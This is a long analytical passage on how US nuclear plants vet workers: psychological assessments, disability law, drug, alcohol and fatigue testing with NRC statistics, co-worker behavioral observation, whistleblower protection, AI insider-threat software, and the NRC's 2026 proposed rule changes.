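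A flag would raise the chance that a person is a saboteur from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 630, but nobody could reasonably refuse a person work on odds that low. A licensee that turned away everyone flagged would exclude thousands of honest workers and still admit two saboteurs.

Defenders of the assessment can fairly reply that the test only triggers an interview. If the interviewer is as accurate as the test and makes independent errors, the interviews would leave about 6 saboteurs and 250 innocent people under suspicion, or about 1 saboteur in 40. That is a large improvement, but still too weak to justify rejecting someone without other evidence. The estimate is probably also too generous, since someone who can fake a questionnaire may be able to fake an interview. The psychologist's recommendation deserves more weight if the background investigation also found threats or unexplained dismissals.

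The other part of the reply is that psychologists also use the assessment to find problems much more common than sabotage. An operator with untreated psychosis or a serious drinking problem could endanger a plant without meaning any harm. If 2,000 of the 100,000 workers had a serious problem of this kind, a test with the same accuracy would do far better:

| | Would-be saboteurs | Workers with a serious impairment |
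|---|---|---|
| Number among 100,000 workers | 10 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 8 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 630 | About 1 in 4 |

An interview is a proportionate response to a one-in-four chance of serious impairment. But 4,900 people without such a problem would also have to discuss their mental health with a psychologist to get or keep their jobs. The burden on them depends on how many the interviewers then clear, and how quickly. During a refueling shutdown, a contractor who waits two weeks for an interview may lose the job to someone else.

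### Disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 restricts medical examinations at work, and a test that can reveal mental illness may count as one. An employer may not give a medical examination before making a job offer. After a conditional offer, it may require one before the person starts, if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it and the results stay confidential. For existing employees, an examination must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

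Whether a psychological test counts as medical depends largely on what it can reveal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, treats a test as medical if it provides evidence that could identify a mental disorder. A test that measures only honesty, tastes or habits is generally not medical. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination. The company had given the test to employees seeking promotion and argued that it had used the answers only to measure personality traits. The court focused on the test's design, which was meant at least in part to reveal mental illness.

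The nuclear assessment counts as a medical examination because 73.56(e) requires a test that can indicate psychopathology. A licensee can comply with the ban on medical examinations before a job offer by making a conditional offer first. The NRC rule requires the assessment only before unescorted access, which may come well after the offer.

The federal requirement matters most for people who already work for the company, such as an office employee moving to a job inside the plant or a guard due for reassessment. An ordinary employer would have to show a business necessity for giving them the MMPI. A licensee can cite the NRC's rule, because EEOC regulations allow an employer to defend an action on the ground that another federal law or regulation required it.

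That defense covers only what the rule requires. In *Albertson's v. Kirkingburg* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed a company to dismiss a truck driver who did not meet a federal eyesight standard, without having to justify the standard itself. But that standard set a measurable minimum, and the NRC's rule sets none for mental health. The licensee must give a test and consider the results, but the reviewing official makes the judgment about each person. If a licensee rejected everyone with a history of depression, it could not claim that the NRC required this. It would have to defend the policy itself, presumably with evidence about how depression affects the particular job.

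## Drug, alcohol and fatigue rules

Most plant workers take the psychological test only once, but they remain subject to drug and alcohol testing for as long as they have access. The rules are in 10 CFR Part 26, which the NRC first issued in 1989. A licensee's fitness-for-duty program must provide reasonable assurance that workers are trustworthy and reliable and are not under the influence of any substance, legal or illegal. It must provide the same assurance that nothing else, such as illness or exhaustion, impairs their ability to work safely.

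### When workers take a test

Condon, Mirick and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Monitoring Program*, an analysis for the NRC, list five occasions for a test:

- **Before access:** Applicants take a test before they first get access, and often again when they return after a break.
- **At random:** The licensee draws names from everyone in the program.
- **For cause:** A worker's behavior suggests drug or alcohol abuse, usually to a supervisor or co-worker.
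- **After an event:** Something has gone wrong, such as a serious injury or a substantial loss of plant safety.
- **Follow-up:** A worker who has broken the rules before must show continued abstinence.

Applicants know when their first test will be and can stop using drugs beforehand, so a pass shows little about their habits. Random tests are harder to prepare for. Licensees must draw names roughly every week and must also test on weekends, holidays and night shifts. Each year, they must conduct at least half as many random tests as there are people in the program.

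The standard drug tests cover marijuana, cocaine, amphetamines, opioids and PCP. In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added MDMA and several prescription painkillers, including oxycodone. Licensees may test for other drugs, but only eight of 71 facilities did so in 2018, according to the NRC's *Operating Experience in 2018 and Policy Considerations* (2019). From 2011 to 2018, these extra tests identified 25 people, 17 of them in for-cause tests. A worker who uses a drug outside the standard list is therefore more likely to be caught because of odd behavior than by a random test.

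Workers may not drink alcohol in the five hours before a shift. A blood alcohol concentration of 0.04% is a violation at any time. Lower limits apply once someone has been at work for at least an hour, because the body has broken down some of the alcohol by then. These lower limits accounted for 42% of the positive alcohol results in 2018.

### From the specimen to the sanction

Suppose the pipefitter from the earlier example takes a urine drug test before getting access. The collector divides the specimen between two bottles and seals them in a tamper-evident bag while the pipefitter watches. The bag goes to a laboratory that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has certified for federal drug testing.

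The laboratory screens the first bottle for drugs and checks that the specimen is genuine. If the screening finds a drug at or above the cutoff level, the laboratory runs a second, more exact test. The laboratory must report the result within five business days of receiving the specimen.

Laboratories make mistakes, so licensees test them too. Every quarter, each licensee must send at least 10 samples with known contents, made to look like real specimens. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), these samples reveal unsatisfactory work every year, including failures to detect drugs. The NRC's *Program Updates* (2023) describes a 2022 case in which a laboratory missed an opioid because an employee had entered the wrong testing code.

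Before a positive laboratory result counts as a violation, a physician called a medical review officer interviews the pipefitter and examines medical records for a legitimate explanation, such as a prescribed painkiller. If there is none, the physician reports a violation to the licensee. The pipefitter can ask a second laboratory to test the other bottle.

The penalty depends on what the worker did. These are the minimums under 10 CFR 26.75, and a licensee may be stricter:

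| Violation | Minimum loss of access |
|---|---|
| First confirmed positive test | 14 days |
| Second confirmed positive test | 5 years |
| Selling, using or possessing illegal drugs, or drinking alcohol, in the protected area | 5 years |
| Cheating or trying to cheat on a test | Permanent |

Someone who tests positive for drugs for the first time can return to nuclear work. A substance abuse expert evaluates the person and recommends any treatment and follow-up tests. But a worker who tries to hide the same drug use permanently loses unescorted access.

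The permanent ban can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A worker who cannot produce enough urine within three hours must get a medical evaluation within five business days. If the worker cannot get an appointment in time, the licensee must treat the failure as a refusal, which counts as cheating. The NRC has proposed allowing 10 business days if the worker has a good reason, a small change for licensees that could prevent some of these bans.

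### What the tests find

Licensees report their results to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every year. The NRC's public list of annual summaries, *Performance Reports*, was last updated in 2020 and ended with 2015. More recent figures come from slides NRC staff presented to a federal advisory board on drug testing.

In 2020, licensees tested 124,398 people and found violations by 1,045 of them (0.84%), according to draft figures in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Experience and Status of Regulatory Issues* (2021). Violations include positive drug or alcohol results, refusals, and specimens that were not genuine. The rate was 0.32% for licensees' own employees and 1.09% for contractors. In random tests alone, the rates were 0.23% and 0.92%.

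The 2018 figures, also in draft, show the results for each kind of test:

| Occasion | Tests | Violations | Employees' rate | Contractors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 81,225 | 827 | 0.43% | 1.08% |
| Random | 56,897 | 210 | 0.17% | 0.68% |
| For cause | 434 | 76 | 8.33% | 21.52% |
| After an event | 496 | 2 | 0% | 0.57% |
| Follow-up | 6,746 | 70 | 0.73% | 1.26% |

About 70% of the violations were found before the person got access. Random tests accounted for 59% of the other 358, and for-cause tests for 21%. About one in six for-cause tests found a violation, a far higher rate than for random tests. Most of the workers whose behavior had raised suspicion still passed, perhaps because they were tired or ill, had taken something the test doesn't cover, or were wrongly suspected.

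The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2006* gives a violation rate of 0.25% in random tests that year. In 2020 the rate was 0.49%. In 2008 the NRC introduced the lower alcohol limits and made checks for false specimens mandatory, so the later tests could find violations that the earlier ones would have missed. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that drug use at plants doubled.

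In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC wrote that contractors test positive two to three times as often as employees in pre-access and random testing. The slides for 2018 to 2020 show a larger gap, with contractors' overall rate between 3.4 and 4.2 times that of employees. This gap is partly due to contractors taking mostly pre-access tests, which find more violations than random ones. But in 2018 contractors' rate in random tests was also four times that of employees.

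The NRC also wrote that identified attempts to cheat make up about 25% to 30% of drug testing violations each year. In 2022 licensees identified 264 attempts, 94% of them by contractors and 76% in pre-access testing. These figures leave out attempts that succeeded. Condon and colleagues point out that a plant with few known attempts may have a strong program, or workers who have found ways to go undetected.

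Construction sites distort the comparison between contractors and employees. Condon and colleagues counted 1,181 known attempts by contractors from 2016 to 2019, 684 of them at two sites in Georgia and South Carolina where companies were building new reactors. Licensees' own employees made 34 attempts in those years, none of them by a licensed reactor operator.

In the same analysis, people in higher-risk kinds of work made 313 of the attempts, or 26% of the total. That probably overstates the danger, because 224 of those attempts were in a category called "other" and only 89 were by people in named jobs such as security, engineering or safety-related maintenance.

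### The chance of a random test

A 50% annual rate does not mean that half the workers take a random test each year, because chance selects some people twice and others not at all. With weekly draws, each draw selects 0.5/52 of the workforce, or just under 1%. If everyone stays in the pool after each draw, a worker's chance of missing all 52 draws is (1 − 0.5/52)^52, or about 61%. The chance of at least one test is therefore about 39% in a year. For longer periods, and for the lower rate that the NRC has proposed for most employees, the chances are:

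| Annual rate | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 78% | 92% |
| 25% | 22% | 53% | 71% |

Random testing is much better at detecting habitual drug use than occasional use, because the odds of detection depend on how often someone uses a drug and how long it remains detectable, as well as on the odds of selection. A daily user will probably fail whenever selected. But someone who takes a drug once a month, when the test can detect it for three days, would test positive on only about one day in 10. That worker's chance of failing a random test in a given year is just under 5% at the 50% rate and about 2.4% at the 25% rate.

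Random testing is also a weak check on people who stay only briefly. A contractor who works at a plant for four weeks during a refueling shutdown has about a 4% chance of being selected, even at the 50% rate. Most such workers are tested only once at that plant, before they get access.

The 50% minimum for random testing applies to the whole workforce, so a plant can comply while testing contractors less often than its own employees. Condon and colleagues found that many plants randomly tested contractors at rates between 30% and 49%, even though contractors had more violations.

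Deterrence depends on what workers believe about these odds and how much they have to lose. A 22% chance of a test may be enough to deter a well-paid operator from using drugs, while a 39% chance may do little to deter a temporary worker who doesn't expect to return.

### The 2026 changes to testing

The NRC's 2026 proposed rule would cut the random testing rate for most licensee employees from 50% to 25%. The 50% rate would still apply to licensed operators, security personnel, staff who run the fitness-for-duty program, and supervisors who direct safety or security work. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would also still apply to contractors. If the final rule requires licensees to meet the 50% rate for contractors as a separate group, some plants will have to test contractors more than they have in the past.

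The argument for the reduction is that random tests of employees find few violations. In 2018, about one in 590 random tests of employees found a violation, compared with about one in 150 for contractors. If the 25% rate had applied to every employee that year and their behavior had stayed the same, licensees would have missed about 30 violations. The actual number would be lower, because people in some of the most sensitive jobs would still be tested at the higher rate. The NRC bases its proposal on about 35 years of such results.

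The main objection is that the low rate among employees may partly result from the testing. Plants have had to test at 50% or more throughout, so their records can't show how employees would behave at 25%. The staff who oversee the program had not asked for the cut. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rulemaking Plan on Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2024) listed many possible changes, but not a lower random rate. The cut appeared after the 2025 executive order directed the agency to reduce burdens on the industry.

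The list of jobs that would keep the 50% rate is also narrower than the critical group in the access rules. It leaves out network administrators and non-licensed operators, unless they fall into another category. The NRC considers these jobs sensitive enough to require psychological reassessment, so it is odd to treat the people who hold them as ordinary employees for drug testing. Adding them to the list would cost little and remove much of the objection.

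A second proposal would let licensees use oral fluid, in practice saliva, for any drug test. They can now use it only when a collector must watch the person provide the specimen, for instance because something suggests cheating. Saliva is easy to collect under observation, which makes cheating harder and spares workers the indignity of being watched while they urinate. But many drugs remain detectable in saliva for less time than in urine, so a random test may miss some earlier use. The change still seems worthwhile, particularly for pre-access tests, where most known cheating attempts occur, because cheating makes up more than a quarter of known drug testing violations.

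The third change would require refresher training on fitness for duty, which includes how to recognize impairment in other people, about every 24 months instead of every 12. The NRC argues that licensees could still train people more often if audits or mistakes revealed a need. But when a worker fails to recognize a problem in a co-worker, that failure leaves nothing for an audit to find. With fewer random tests, plants would also depend more on co-workers to notice impairment, so making both changes together is harder to justify than making either alone.

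At plants with very small staffs, workers may notice a pattern in who has already been tested and guess when the next test is likely. The proposal would require these plants to join a shared pool in which an outside administrator draws names from several companies. In a separate proposal in May 2026, the NRC offered still looser options for microreactors and similar low-risk designs. Pillsbury explains that some of these plants could use hair tests or entrance sensors that screen people for drugs and alcohol. A few could design their own programs if they showed that the reactor would stay within a set radiation limit without operators' help or despite operators' errors.

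### Work hours and fatigue

Part 26 also limits working hours, because an exhausted operator can be as dangerous as a drunk one. The limits cover operators, armed guards, certain maintenance staff and others whose work directly affects safety or security. Under 10 CFR 26.205, they may work no more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days, and they normally get at least 10 hours off between shifts. Licensees can waive the limits in some circumstances, after a supervisor assesses the worker. Licensees must also assess any worker who seems too tired to do the job, even if the worker's hours are within the limits.

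The NRC's proposal would allow alternative limits for up to 60 days when staff have to live at the plant, for example because of a severe storm or an epidemic. The agency permitted similar arrangements during the COVID-19 pandemic. Replacing a crew may be impossible in such conditions, but 60 days is a long time for people to work under strain. The NRC would also stop requiring annual reports on fatigue and waivers. It says waivers are few and have become rarer, and that inspectors could still see the records. But the agency would find it harder to notice a rise in waivers across the industry.

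### Impairment and trustworthiness

A breath test for alcohol gives a fair indication of whether someone is fit to work at that moment, but a urine test for drugs does not, because traces can remain after the effects have worn off. Marijuana can stay detectable for days or even weeks. In 2020 it accounted for about 44% of the results behind contractors' violations, compared with 16% for alcohol, so many of these contractors may have been sober when they gave the specimen.

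The NRC has always used the tests to judge character as well. When it issued the original rule in 1989, it argued that someone who uses illegal drugs "cannot be relied upon to obey laws of a health and safety nature" and might not follow a plant's strict procedures either. That argument infers a lot about behavior at work from behavior at home, and it has become weaker for marijuana now that many states allow its use. A better version of the argument is that these workers knew the rule, knew they might be tested and knew their jobs depended on passing, so a positive result is evidence of poor self-control or a casual attitude to this particular rule.

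The 2026 proposal would go further in judging conduct separately from impairment. At present, if a worker admits taking another person's prescription drug, the medical review officer must find clinical signs of abuse before reporting a positive test. The NRC would remove that condition. A worker who once took a spouse's painkiller for a bad back could then have a violation on file despite showing no sign of addiction or of impairment at work.

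Cheating on a drug test is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than drug use is, which is a good reason to punish it more severely. Condon and colleagues call it "conclusive evidence" that a person is not trustworthy and reliable enough for access. It proves that the person was willing to deceive the licensee about something important. But somebody who cheats to hide weekend marijuana use and keep a job may have no wish to harm the plant, and a malicious insider who doesn't use drugs has no reason to cheat.

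*Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) distinguishes between two aims of programs like this one, which are to stop insider threats and to ensure that people in sensitive jobs are reliable and mentally and physically suitable. Drug testing serves the second aim far better. It can help stop insider threats if addiction has left a worker short of money, or if an outsider could use a hidden habit for blackmail. The NRC's figures don't show how often that happens, because they record what people tested positive for but not what they did afterward.

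## Behavioral observation by co-workers and supervisors

Background checks and drug tests take place at intervals, but co-workers see one another every shift. The NRC therefore requires everyone in a licensee's access authorization program to watch for and report worrying behavior by others in it. The main requirement, 10 CFR 73.56(f), concerns threats to safety and security, including possible sabotage. The fitness-for-duty rules also require people to report signs of drug use, drinking, fatigue and other impairment.

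### Training, self-reporting and the annual review

According to the eCFR, workers must complete training in behavioral observation and pass a comprehensive examination before they get access. Those who fail need more training before they try again. About every 12 months, workers must take refresher training or pass another examination. The training can be a lecture, a video, a computer course or assigned reading, and the rule sets no minimum length, so how much workers learn depends heavily on the licensee. The NRC's inspector general criticized observer training in 2010.

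The duty to report applies at every rank. A contract welder who sees a shift manager behaving strangely must tell a supervisor, another designated manager or the reviewing official.

Anyone who has access, or has applied for it, must also promptly report their own arrests, indictments, criminal charges and convictions, along with any other legal action that could lead to jail or a court order, or that requires a court appearance. Speeding tickets, parking violations and minor civil matters are exempt. On the day the report arrives, the reviewing official must evaluate the circumstances and decide again on the worker's access. Failing to report is sufficient cause for a licensee to end access, whatever the outcome of the legal case.

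Supervisors must also review each worker's behavior, trustworthiness and reliability at least once every 365 days. If the supervisor has not seen enough of the worker to form an informed opinion, the worker must have an interview. When a review is overdue, the licensee must withdraw the worker's access until someone completes it. A worker who is outside any access authorization program for more than 30 days in a row also loses access, because nobody has been responsible for observing that person.

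### What workers learn to look for

The industry describes behavioral observation broadly. NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* says each worker learns to look for "unusual behavior" and report it. In practice, that means noticing a change in someone's normal behavior, so an observer has to know the person fairly well.

The most detailed public guidance is NRC's *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors*, which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the agency in 2014. They compared observation programs at government agencies, airports and other organizations and reviewed research on warning signs. They found good indicators of drug use, drinking and mental health problems, which often visibly change behavior. Indicators of terrorism were much weaker. Studies had found no single terrorist personality, and the researchers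 expected a committed terrorist to follow site rules, fit in and avoid attention.

Watching what people do is therefore more useful for detecting deliberate threats than judging their character. The NRC report's examples include undue interest in a plant's security features and unusual curiosity about operations outside a worker's own area. It also reproduces a Los Angeles police list of suspicious activities, such as photographing security cameras or watching how guards respond in drills. The researchers thought such checklists were useful for training but unsuitable for daily use at a plant, where people move around and do many different jobs.

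Two articles in the review identify social isolation and an uncompromising ideology as common among terrorists. The researchers conceded that these traits are hard to use in an observation program but still wanted training to discuss them. Such training seems risky because many harmless people are solitary or hold strong beliefs, and a short course may leave workers suspicious of the wrong colleagues.

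Temporary workers are harder to observe. The NRC report notes that high turnover at construction sites gives supervisors little time to learn how a person usually behaves. Supervisors have the same problem during a four-week refueling shutdown. Yet *Security during the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Branch and Baker, 2009) lists observation by co-workers and supervisors among the typical defenses against drug and alcohol impairment. Such impairment is more common among construction workers than in other occupations, so observation is likely to work worst in the groups where impairment is most common.

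### Following one report

In a hypothetical case, an equipment operator has worked at a plant for six years. An instrument technician on the same crew notices that the operator has stopped eating with the others, has twice entered an electrical equipment room without a work order, and has asked a guard how long a patrol takes. Any of these could be innocent, but the technician mentions all three to the crew's supervisor.

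The supervisor must promptly pass the report to the reviewing official, even if the supervisor sees nothing to worry about. The official must then reassess the operator's access, but can decide what the reassessment should include. In this case, the official might examine badge records, interview the operator, order a new criminal records check and arrange a psychological evaluation.

The operator does not automatically lose access in the meantime. The official must withdraw or terminate it only if there is reason to believe that the operator's trustworthiness or reliability is questionable. Missed lunches alone would hardly meet that test, but the unexplained visits to the equipment room probably would. Depending on what the official learns, the case could end in different ways:

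- **Access kept:** By noon, the official learns that the operator was covering for a sick colleague, whose work orders explain both visits. The question about patrols came up because a guard had delayed a job. The operator keeps access throughout.
- **Access withdrawn for the time being:** Nobody can explain the visits, so the official withdraws access that afternoon. The operator turns out to be drinking heavily after a divorce. The official restores access once the operator has had treatment and medical staff have confirmed that the operator is fit for duty.
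- **Access ended:** The records check reveals a recent arrest for assault that the operator failed to report. The official terminates access, and the operator must disclose this when applying to any other plant.

A licensee generally cannot require applicants to disclose a temporary withdrawal of access that another plant has since resolved in their favor. A technician may be more willing to report a friend if a mistaken report won't affect the friend's later job applications.

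### How often co-workers report

Most of the evidence comes from people with government security clearances, who have a similar duty to report one another. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US military research group, has studied clearance holders for decades. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) draws on interviews with 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies, focus groups with supervisors and employees, and a review of earlier research. The managers agreed that co-workers very rarely report each other. Supervisors report somewhat more often, and people report themselves most often. These were impressions, because none of the agencies kept data on this.

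One of the earlier studies that Wood and Marshall-Mies reviewed examined 864 cases from fiscal year 1998 in which an agency revoked a clearance. Supervisors supplied 13% of the damaging information about military personnel and 4% to 5% of the damaging information about civilians and contractors. Co-workers supplied about 1% or less.

Another study sampled 4,721 files from routine rechecks, in which investigators question people who know the clearance holder. In the Defense Department's cases, supervisors provided relevant information in 3% of the rechecks that included them, compared with 1% for co-workers and 16% for former spouses. Most clearance holders probably had no serious problem to report, so the low figures do not prove that colleagues were hiding anything. Investigators spoke to former spouses in only a small share of cases, and those cases may have been unusual.

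A better measure is how often people report misconduct they have seen. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees fairness in federal employment, asked 13,432 government employees about this in 1992. Among the 281 who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35% reported it. Among the 23 who had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, 78% reported it. The second group is tiny, but the pattern fits what Wood and Marshall-Mies heard in their focus groups. People there were reluctant to report personal problems ("You don't want to play God," one supervisor said) but willing to report serious security violations.

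Even when a serious problem is known to the organization, it may not reach the people responsible for security. Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, took events already recorded in five Defense Department data sources and looked for matching reports in the department's security clearance system. Their sample covered about 200,000 people, nearly all of them in the military. The table shows a selection of their results, using the most generous criteria for a match:

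| Event | Number of cases | Share with a matching security report |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 18.8% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 33.8% |
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 9.3% |
| Arrest | 687 | 14.3% |
| Discharge from the military for drugs | 20,875 | 35.0% |

For most events, the study counted a report if someone filed it within six months under a relevant category. It may have missed some reports, particularly before discharges, which can take a long time. The study also could not show whether commanders had dealt with the problem locally. Still, the drug test results are striking because the laboratory sends every positive result to the person's commander. Somebody in authority knew and did not file the report, so those failures had little to do with reluctance to inform on a friend.

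Nuclear plants differ from the military in ways that should improve reporting. A supervisor at a plant has to pass reports to a single reviewing official, who works for the same company and can act at once. Workers may also find it easier to see why a drunk colleague is dangerous near a reactor than why one is dangerous when handling documents. However, these differences don't show that reporting at plants is actually better.

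Drug and alcohol testing offers some indirect evidence on how well observation works. For-cause tests, which usually follow a concern from a supervisor or co-worker, find violations far more often than random tests do. Observation can therefore be very efficient at finding impairment when people report their concerns, but the test results don't measure how many workers noticed something and kept quiet.

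### Warning signs before insider acts

The case for observation also depends on whether insiders give themselves away. A Defense Department commission concluded in 1985 that in almost every recent espionage case, a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have affected the spy's continued access. Wood and Marshall-Mies describe how a co-worker's report helped to catch Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel. They also describe how colleagues of the Navy spy Jerry Whitworth knew he took classified papers home but assumed he was catching up on work.

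Warning signs seem more useful than they are when they are identified by studying only known spies. The commission started with people who had committed espionage and found worrying conduct in their pasts. To know how well such conduct predicts espionage, it would also have needed to count loyal employees who had done the same things. Colleagues should still report anyone who takes secret papers home, because that is a clear violation whatever the motive. Heavy drinking and money trouble are far more common, and most people who have these problems never become spies.

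### Objections to peer reporting

One objection is that people will not inform on their friends. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, whose work Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize, argued that people learn from childhood to value loyalty to their peers and despise informers. On this view, a regulation is unlikely to overcome such a deep moral rule, especially when a colleague's problem seems private.

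Licensees can reply that reporting may help the colleague. One convicted spy said from prison that he wished someone had told a supervisor he was struggling. At a plant, even a first positive drug test doesn't necessarily end a career. But co-workers will believe that reporting can help only if they have seen people return to work. A summary of a 2019 PERSEREC study by the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics, or OPA, suggests that a clear and trusted reporting system can increase reporting. Experts in that study also recommended more training with realistic scenarios.

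The NRC's rule is also vague. It asks workers to report "questionable behavior patterns", which could mean almost anything. PERSEREC has noted that mental health concerns lack the clear thresholds that exist for arrests and financial problems. A short list of serious behaviors would be easier to apply. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended one, and ODNI's *Personnel Security*, a web page from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, now lists behaviors that "require little or no speculation".

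A short list of things to report works well for detecting spying, where the act itself often breaks a security rule. It works less well at a plant, where a depressed or exhausted operator could cause an accident without breaking any rule beforehand. A plant could reasonably combine a list of things workers must always report with softer guidance for changes in a colleague's mood or habits. The current rule doesn't distinguish between the two, so in principle a worker has the same duty to report both.

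Vague signs also leave room for prejudice. At airports across the country, the Transportation Security Administration had officers watch passengers for suspicious behavior before it had validated the signs they were looking for. The 2014 NRC report recounts that congressional auditors criticized this in 2010 and still found weaknesses in the agency's validation study three years later. Co-workers have the advantage of knowing the person, unlike airport officers, but they can also hold grudges.

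The main safeguard against a false report is the reviewing official's duty to investigate it. The 2014 guidance also recommends relying on several observations over time, because a single one proves little. A licensee may withhold the name of the person who made the report. This protects honest observers from revenge but makes it hard for the accused to show that a report was malicious. The protection is probably necessary, since about two-fifths of the federal employees in the 1992 survey who reported fraud, waste or abuse said they had suffered or been threatened with retaliation. Because the accused may not know the source, the reviewing official, who can, has to consider whether the observer had a motive to lie.

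The last objection is that constant watching could make a plant less safe. Plants depend on workers to admit mistakes, say when they are too tired to work and ask for help. A worker who expects such an admission to start an access review may say nothing. Supervisors can reduce this fear by treating an honest admission as a sign of reliability, but the rule doesn't require them to. The harm from lost trust is hard to measure because it consists largely of workers not speaking up.

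### Protection for workers who raise safety concerns

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids licensees and their contractors to punish workers for raising safety concerns. It protects workers who tell their employer or the NRC about a possible violation of NRC requirements, testify about a violation, or refuse to take part in an illegal practice after telling the employer why it is illegal. Punishment includes dismissal and changes to pay or working conditions.

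The NRC can fine a licensee that breaks the rule or take action against its license. A worker who wants a job or lost pay back must complain to the Department of Labor, generally within 180 days. An employer may still act against a worker who has raised concerns if it has a legitimate reason unrelated to those concerns.

Suppose an engineer tells the NRC about faulty welds, and a week later a manager reports the engineer for erratic behavior. The reviewing official has to take the manager's report seriously, because the engineer may be unwell. But if the engineer loses access and then the job, the licensee will have to show that the complaint to the NRC had nothing to do with it. A careful official would look for evidence from people other than the manager and record the reasons for the decision.

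The rule is less clearly helpful to observers, because it was written for people who report violations and does not mention behavioral observation. A worker who reports a drunk colleague operating equipment is describing a possible violation and has a good claim to protection, but a worker who reports only that a colleague seems withdrawn has a weaker one. The 2014 NRC report recommends that employers protect everyone who reports unusual behavior, but this recommendation is not enforceable.

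### The 2026 proposal on supervisory reviews

The NRC has proposed dropping the annual review for workers whose supervisors see them often enough to have an informed opinion of their behavior, trustworthiness and reliability. The agency considers the review redundant for these workers. Others would still be reviewed every 365 days.

That argument assumes that supervisors who see a problem will report it without a prompt. But the managers whom Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed said supervisors often denied that a behavior was serious and delayed reporting it until it was too late to help the employee or prevent a security breach. An annual review at least requires a supervisor to think about each person and record a judgment. It also sets a deadline, because access lapses if nobody does the review.

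On the other hand, supervisors have told investigators little even when asked directly. If most annual reviews are a formality, dropping them would make few workers less safe. Figures on how many reviews have led to a reassessment would help settle the question, but the proposal's explanation gives none.

The review is more worth keeping for the critical group, because psychologists can use it when they reassess these workers. Operators and armed guards usually work closely with their supervisors, so many of them would no longer have a review. The NRC could keep the requirement for this group at modest cost.

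The proposal would also end credit rechecks and allow longer gaps between many criminal-history rechecks, so it would rely more on observation. Managers told Wood and Marshall-Mies that employees often disclosed their own problems just before a periodic recheck. Longer gaps could therefore reduce voluntary disclosures as well as checks, although automatic arrest notices would make up for some of the loss.

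### Software that flags behavior

Some organizations now use software to look for behavior that people might miss. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews such tools for nuclear facilities. The software typically learns what is normal for a person or group and flags large departures from it. It may analyze video, computer use, digital messages or movements through a building. Other systems look for physical signs of fatigue or intoxication.

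Software has some advantages over co-workers. It can run all night, compare records from several systems and flag a popular colleague as readily as an unpopular one. In the earlier example, it might have detected the operator's entry into a room without a work order before the technician noticed it.

Despite these advantages, Baweja and colleagues conclude that nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat. Known cases are so rare that developers have little data for training or testing a system. They have to use substitutes, such as simulated incidents, and good results on those may not carry over to a real plant.

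False alarms would also add up because the software makes a new judgment every day. At a hypothetical plant with 1,000 workers who each work 250 days a year, software that wrongly flags each worker on 0.5% of working days would produce 1,250 false alarms a year. If the errors are independent, about 71% of innocent workers would be flagged at least once during the year. Reviewing officials would learn to ignore the alarms, or would spend most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

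Human review is the usual answer, and Baweja and colleagues insist on it. But they also cite evidence that people tend to trust automated systems even when the systems are wrong. Many systems produce results without an explanation that a reviewer can check. A reviewing official who ends someone's access has to give reasons, and an unexplained risk score is a weak one. The software may also be less accurate for some groups of workers than for others.

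Automated monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because a system may need to collect badge records, messages and health-related data in one place to learn what is normal. Like the vetting files, that collection would need close protection, and some AI systems can reveal parts of their training data. Workers who know that software reads their messages may also become more careful about what they tell each other, including about safety.

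Automation is easier to justify for events that need little interpretation, such as an arrest or an attempt to open a door without permission. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended that the Defense Department consider sending such records straight to its security system, without waiting for a commander to decide whether to report them. An alert alone is not enough. In their study, an automated monitoring program had already notified each arrested person's command, but about six in seven arrests still had no matching security report six months later.

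## The decision to grant or deny access, and how it can be challenged

Everything a company learns about a worker, from the first reference check to a co-worker's report years later, goes to the reviewing official. According to the eCFR, the official can grant access only if all the required information, taken together, supports it, but can deny or end access because of disqualifying information before the other checks are finished.

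Any unresolved doubt counts against the applicant. This is sensible when the possible harm is so large, and it lets a company remove a dangerous worker without waiting for a credit report. But an official who stops at the first bad finding may never see the evidence that would have explained it.

### What counts against an applicant

Unlike the drug and alcohol rules, the access rule sets no minimum penalties. It names some conduct, such as falsifying a personal history, as "sufficient cause" to deny access, but does not require the official to do so.

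The industry manual, the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 03-01, is more specific about what the official must consider. It defines "potentially disqualifying information" as anything derogatory. Its examples include a criminal record, a bad report from an employer or reference, evidence of drug or alcohol abuse, financial trouble such as bankruptcy or tax liens, and a mismatch between what the applicant disclosed and what investigators found. The official must evaluate all of this against the company's own criteria.

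Plants therefore consider the same kinds of information but may weigh it differently. Every plant must look at a bankruptcy, for example, but the manual's definition doesn't specify how large or recent the bankruptcy has to be to matter. One plant might reject an applicant whom another would have accepted.

Suppose the pipefitter from the earlier example wrote that the boiler repair job ended in a layoff, but the firm's manager tells the investigator that the pipefitter was fired for fighting. The apparent lie may matter more than the fight. The official could deny access that afternoon, before the fingerprint results arrive.

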